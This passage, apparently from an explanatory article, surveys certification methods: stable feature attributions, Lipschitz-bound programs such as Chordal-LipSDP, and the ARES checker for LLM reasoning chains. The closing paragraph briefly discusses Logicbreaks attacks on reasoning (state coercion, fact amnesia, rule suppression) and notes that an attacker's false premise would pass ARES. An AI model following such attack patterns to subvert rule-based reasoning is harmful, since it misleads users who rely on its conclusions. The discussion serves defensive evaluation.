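The Logicbreaks theorems concern the hand-built reasoner. Much of Xue's other research computes certificates for networks that have already been trained. A certificate is a proven bound on what a particular network can do. It applies only to that network, but it can cover far more inputs than anyone could test. Xue's certificates concern classifiers, small networks that model physical systems, and written chains of reasoning. None of them bounds the effect of a jailbreak suffix on a chatbot.

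### Stable explanations through random masking

A feature attribution explains a prediction by identifying the parts of the input that mattered most. In *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, Xue, Alur and Wong (2023) show a classifier that recognizes a goldfish from the selected quarter of an image's patches but switches to "axolotl" when one more patch is revealed. They call an explanation stable if revealing more of the input never changes the prediction. If an explanation selects 16 of 64 patches, there are 2⁴⁸ (about 280 trillion) ways to reveal some of the other 48, which is too many to check individually.

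Their method, multiplicative smoothing, replaces the classifier with one that averages the original's class probabilities over many randomly masked copies of the image. Each mask keeps each patch with probability λ and blanks out the rest.

Averaging limits the influence of each patch because a newly revealed patch makes a difference only under the masks that keep it. Those masks make up a share λ of the total, and no probability can change by more than 1, so the average for any class moves by at most λ. Revealing r patches moves it by at most rλ. In the worst case, the leading class loses that much and the runner-up gains as much, so the gap between them shrinks by 2rλ. The prediction therefore holds up to a radius of

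r = (gap between the top two classes)/(2λ).

Suppose λ = 1/8 and the smoothed classifier gives "goldfish" 0.7 and "axolotl" 0.2 when only the explanation is visible. The gap is 0.5, so the radius is 0.5/(2 × 1/8) = 2 patches, although in the worst case the two classes tie at the second patch. The gap is at most 1, so the radius at this λ is at most 4 patches. A radius of at least one patch requires a λ of 1/2 or less.

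This argument works for any classifier and requires only that each patch is visible in the right share of masks, so the patches do not have to be masked independently. Independent masking of 64 patches would require an average over 2⁶⁴ masks. Xue and colleagues instead use 64 linked masks, arranged so that at λ = 1/8 each patch is visible in exactly 8 of them, and get the exact average from 64 runs of the classifier.

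They tested the method on two image classifiers, Vision Transformer and ResNet50, and on RoBERTa, a language model that classified the sentiment of tweets. They computed certificates on 2,000 inputs for each model. They also certified how many patches outside the explanation could be removed from the full image, using the same formula with the full image's gap. These radii were larger, since a classifier is more confident when it is given most of the image.

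The certificates are conservative. When the researchers searched for additions that would change Vision Transformer's prediction, they often found none even after revealing half of the image, far beyond the certified radius. The search can miss such additions, so the true radius lies somewhere between the certified radius and the search's estimate.

Accuracy fell as λ decreased, most sharply for ResNet50. Xue and colleagues described this loss as small in 2023, but in 2025 Xue and other co-authors wrote of "severe performance trade-offs". The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, not the original. A stable explanation is not necessarily informative, since one that includes every patch is perfectly stable.

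### Estimating stability by sampling

In *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025) ask how often a prediction stays the same when features are added, instead of whether it always does. Their measure, soft stability, is the share of all possible additions of up to r features that leave the prediction unchanged. They estimate it by running the classifier on randomly drawn additions and counting how often the prediction stays the same.

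Estimating the rate to within ε with probability at least 1 − δ takes ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) samples. With ε = δ = 0.1, that is 150 samples, regardless of the size of the model or the number of features. The method needs no smoothing because it measures the rate directly, whereas the earlier certificate had to limit the influence of every feature in advance.

In tests on Vision Transformer, two ResNets and RoBERTa, sampling gave informative guarantees well beyond 1/(2λ), where multiplicative smoothing gives none. Sampling also showed differences between explanation methods on images, where LIME and SHAP had the highest stability rates, but the differences were less clear on RoBERTa. Multiplicative smoothing remained competitive on RoBERTa for small additions, but only with λ = 1/8, which hides seven eighths of the text on average.

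Mild smoothing, with λ of at least 1/2, still helped, especially for the ResNets, and reduced accuracy only slightly. To explain this, Jin and colleagues split the classifier's score into contributions from groups of features, where each contribution counts only if every feature in its group is visible. A random mask keeps all k features of a group with probability λᵏ, so smoothing multiplies that group's contribution by λᵏ. Smoothing therefore multiplies their bound on the share of harmful additions by at most λ. With λ = 1/2, a bound of 40 percent falls to 20 percent or less.

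The printed proof omits groups that mix new features with ones already in the explanation. Including them makes the original bound larger, but smoothing still shrinks it by the same factor. More seriously, the theorem keeps the distance to the decision boundary fixed, although smoothing can move the score closer to that boundary. The result explains why smoothing may help but does not guarantee that it will.

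Sampling also gives weaker assurance. If all 150 samples leave the prediction unchanged, we can be 90 percent confident that at most about 1.5 percent of additions would change it. In these experiments, an image has 196 patches and the explanation names 49, so there are about 530,000 ways to add up to three more. Roughly 8,000 of them could still change the prediction, and an attacker needs only one. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their certificates are statistical and may not be enough where the stakes are high.

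### Bounding a network's sensitivity

Multiplicative smoothing builds a limit on sensitivity into the classifier. For an ordinary network, someone has to compute that limit. The Lipschitz constant of a network f is the smallest number L for which

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖

holds for all inputs x and y. If L is 3, changing the input by 0.1 changes the output by at most 0.3. Computing L exactly is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast on all large networks, so researchers look for upper bounds. The simplest is to multiply the largest stretching factors of all the layers, but this is often far too high because the direction that one layer stretches most may be one that the next layer shrinks.

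The small network f(x) = tanh(x + 1) − tanh(x − 1), which has one input and two hidden neurons, shows the difference. The function tanh is a smooth S-shaped curve whose slope is always between 0 and 1. The steepest slope of f is about 0.93, while multiplying the layers' stretching factors gives √2 × √2 = 2.

LipSDP, which Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues introduced in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), does better by using the limit on the slope. If a neuron's input changes by u and its output by v, then v lies between 0 and u, so v(u − v) is never negative. The method gives each neuron i a multiplier tᵢ ≥ 0 and looks for the smallest ρ such that

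‖change in output‖² − ρ‖change in input‖² + Σ tᵢvᵢ(uᵢ − vᵢ) ≤ 0

for all possible values of the changes. In the real network the sum is at least 0, so the rest of the expression is at most 0, and L is at most √ρ.

In the example, both neurons receive the same change d. With t₁ = t₂ = 2 and ρ = 1, the left-hand side simplifies to −(v₁ + v₂ − d)², which is never positive. The bound is therefore 1, close to the true value of 0.93. For larger networks, a computer finds the multipliers by semidefinite programming, a type of optimization in which a matrix must satisfy a similar "never positive" condition.

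### Splitting one large condition into small ones

The matrix in LipSDP has a row for every input and hidden neuron, so the program quickly becomes too large to solve as the network grows. Xue, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks*, reduce the computation by using the fact that each neuron receives input only from the layer before it. With one multiplier per neuron, an entry of the matrix can be nonzero only if it pairs neurons in the same layer or in adjacent layers.

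Suppose a network has ten layers of 100 neurons, counting the input as the first. LipSDP then needs one condition on a 1000 × 1000 matrix. Xue and colleagues replace it with nine conditions on 200 × 200 matrices, one for each pair of adjacent layers. The small matrices overlap because adjacent pairs share a layer. Layer 2, for example, belongs to both the first and second pairs. The solver may divide the shared entries between the two matrices in any way, as long as the parts add up to the entries of the original matrix.

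If each small matrix satisfies its condition, so does their sum. The converse holds whenever the pattern of nonzero entries is chordal, meaning that any loop of four or more linked neurons has a shortcut across it. The layered pattern is chordal, so the split program, Chordal-LipSDP, gives the same bound as LipSDP. The time needed to solve such a condition grows at least with the cube of the matrix size. By that measure, the nine small conditions take 9 × 200³ = 72 million units of work instead of 1000³ = 1 billion, about 14 times less before overhead.

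The researchers timed both programs on 50 networks with random weights, up to 50 layers deep and 50 neurons wide. Chordal-LipSDP was much faster on networks deeper than 20 layers but not always on those with 10 or fewer, where its overhead could outweigh the time saved. Multiplying the layers' stretching factors took less than 0.1 seconds in every case, so the tighter bound still takes considerably longer to compute.

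Xue and colleagues also reported that adding multipliers for pairs of neurons improved the bounds by a factor of ten or more, but this improvement is not valid. Pauli, Koch and colleagues had already shown in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* (2020) that the original LipSDP paper was wrong to allow such coupled multipliers. These multipliers rely on the slope limit also applying to the difference between two neurons, so that (v₁ − v₂)((u₁ − u₂) − (v₁ − v₂)) is never negative.

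The example above, which matches one from Pauli and colleagues up to a constant, shows the error. Since u₁ = u₂ = d, the coupled term is −(v₁ − v₂)², which cancels the squared change in the output. Any positive ρ then satisfies the condition, so the program wrongly certifies that the output hardly changes. The output can change because the two neurons sit at different points on the tanh curve and respond differently to the same change.

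Xue and colleagues later added a footnote acknowledging that only the version without coupling certifies the Lipschitz constant. This limitation does not affect the method of splitting the matrix or its agreement with LipSDP when each neuron has its own multiplier.

### From sensitivity to safety verification

A Lipschitz constant describes a network's sensitivity everywhere, but an engineer may want to know whether all inputs in a certain region lead to safe outputs. *Chordal Sparsity for SDP-based Neural Network Verification* (Xue, Lindemann and Alur, 2022) applies the same idea to DeepSDP, a semidefinite program for such questions, using only the valid, uncoupled multipliers.

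A safety condition can relate the output directly to the input, which links the first and last layers and turns the chain of layers into a loop. To restore the chordal pattern, the researchers treat the last layer as linked to every other layer. With ten layers of size 100, this gives eight conditions of size 301 instead of one of size 1001. A further step splits most of these into conditions of sizes 201 and 101. Any solution of the resulting program is valid, but the researchers only conjecture that the program is as tight as the original. They found no loss of accuracy in their experiments.

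For the tests, they trained small networks to predict how a cart with a pole balanced on it moves in 0.05 seconds, then chained up to 30 copies to predict further ahead. The longest chain had 120 hidden layers of 40 neurons each. DeepSDP sometimes ran out of memory after only three copies, even on a machine with 692 GB. But rewriting the original program in an equivalent form often made it more than ten times faster, and it then beat the first split version on nearly all of these tests. The doubly split version still scaled best for deep networks.

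Neither program makes wide layers easier to handle, because each small matrix must still include two whole layers. Both programs also assume a network that alternates between weight matrices and a fixed activation function. Attention does not fit this form because it multiplies quantities that all depend on the input. These programs therefore cannot certify the transformers in Logicbreaks.

Width remains a problem for newer solvers. According to *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025), methods based on LipSDP are still much less scalable than multiplying the layers' stretching factors. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) handles one layer at a time with a small program or a direct formula, and bounds sensitivity within a chosen region instead of everywhere. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) reviews faster methods that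 give only an approximate bound. It also reviews EP-LipSDP, which keeps the optimal bound by turning the program into an eigenvalue problem. Chordal-LipSDP keeps the optimal bound too, but it uses a general-purpose solver to handle many linked conditions at once.

### Checking reasoning chains step by step

Xue has worked on a certificate for the text that language models produce. *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue and colleagues, 2025) addresses errors that spread from one step to later ones. If a model makes a mistake in step 3 and reasons correctly from it in step 4, a checker that accepts step 3 as a premise will approve step 4. The paper's method, ARES, judges each step using only earlier statements that have passed the same test.

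ARES starts with the statements given in the problem, which it normally takes as true. For each step in turn, a language model estimates the probability that the current premises imply it. ARES adds the step to the premises with that probability and otherwise leaves it out. It repeats this process many times, and a step's score is its average probability over the runs. Steps that score below a threshold count as errors.

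One test problem resembles the crafting game, with rules such as H3→AZ and SG→C6. The chain correctly derives AZ, then uses a nonexistent rule, AZ→SG, and finally applies the real rule SG→C6. ARES scored the last two steps 0, whereas a checker that used all earlier steps as premises gave the final step a perfect score. Only the step to SG would violate soundness in Logicbreaks as well, because soundness there is judged by comparing each state with the one just before it.

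The guarantee resembles the one for soft stability. For a chain of m steps, ln(2m/δ)/(2ε²) runs are enough to estimate every score within ε of its true value with probability at least 1 − δ. Ten steps with ε = δ = 0.1 require 265 runs. The true value is the score that the judging model would produce over infinitely many runs, so the guarantee covers sampling error but not the judge's mistakes. If the judge consistently accepts a false inference, ARES will give that inference a high score.

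Weiqiu You and colleagues compared ARES with seven other methods on four datasets, using two small language models as judges. The table gives macro-F1, which averages how well a method identifies correct steps and how well it identifies incorrect ones. A perfect score is 1.

| Dataset | GPT-4o-mini: ARES | GPT-4o-mini: best other | Qwen3-4B: ARES | Qwen3-4B: best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClaimTrees (artificial rules) | 0.903 | 0.628 | 0.723 | 0.521 |
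| CaptainCookRecipes (cooking steps) | 0.633 | 0.589 | 0.517 | 0.601 |
| DeltaBench (long reasoning chains) | 0.708 | 0.699 | 0.498 | 0.579 |
| PRMBench (mathematics) | 0.640 | 0.643 | 0.636 | 0.675 |

ARES had the highest score in four of the eight cases. Its lead was large on ClaimTrees, which the researchers built to contain spreading errors, and it scored at least 0.89 there even on chains of 50 steps. Such errors are rarer and not always labeled in the naturally occurring chains, so its advantage was smaller. With the weaker judge, Qwen3-4B, another method scored higher on every dataset except ClaimTrees.

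A check of this kind would be an incomplete defense against the attacks in Logicbreaks. It could catch state coercion, where the model asserts something that does not follow. But after fact amnesia or rule suppression, every step the model writes may be sound, because the failure is a missing step. ARES would also accept an attacker's false statement if it appeared among the given facts, unless someone had assigned it a low probability in advance.
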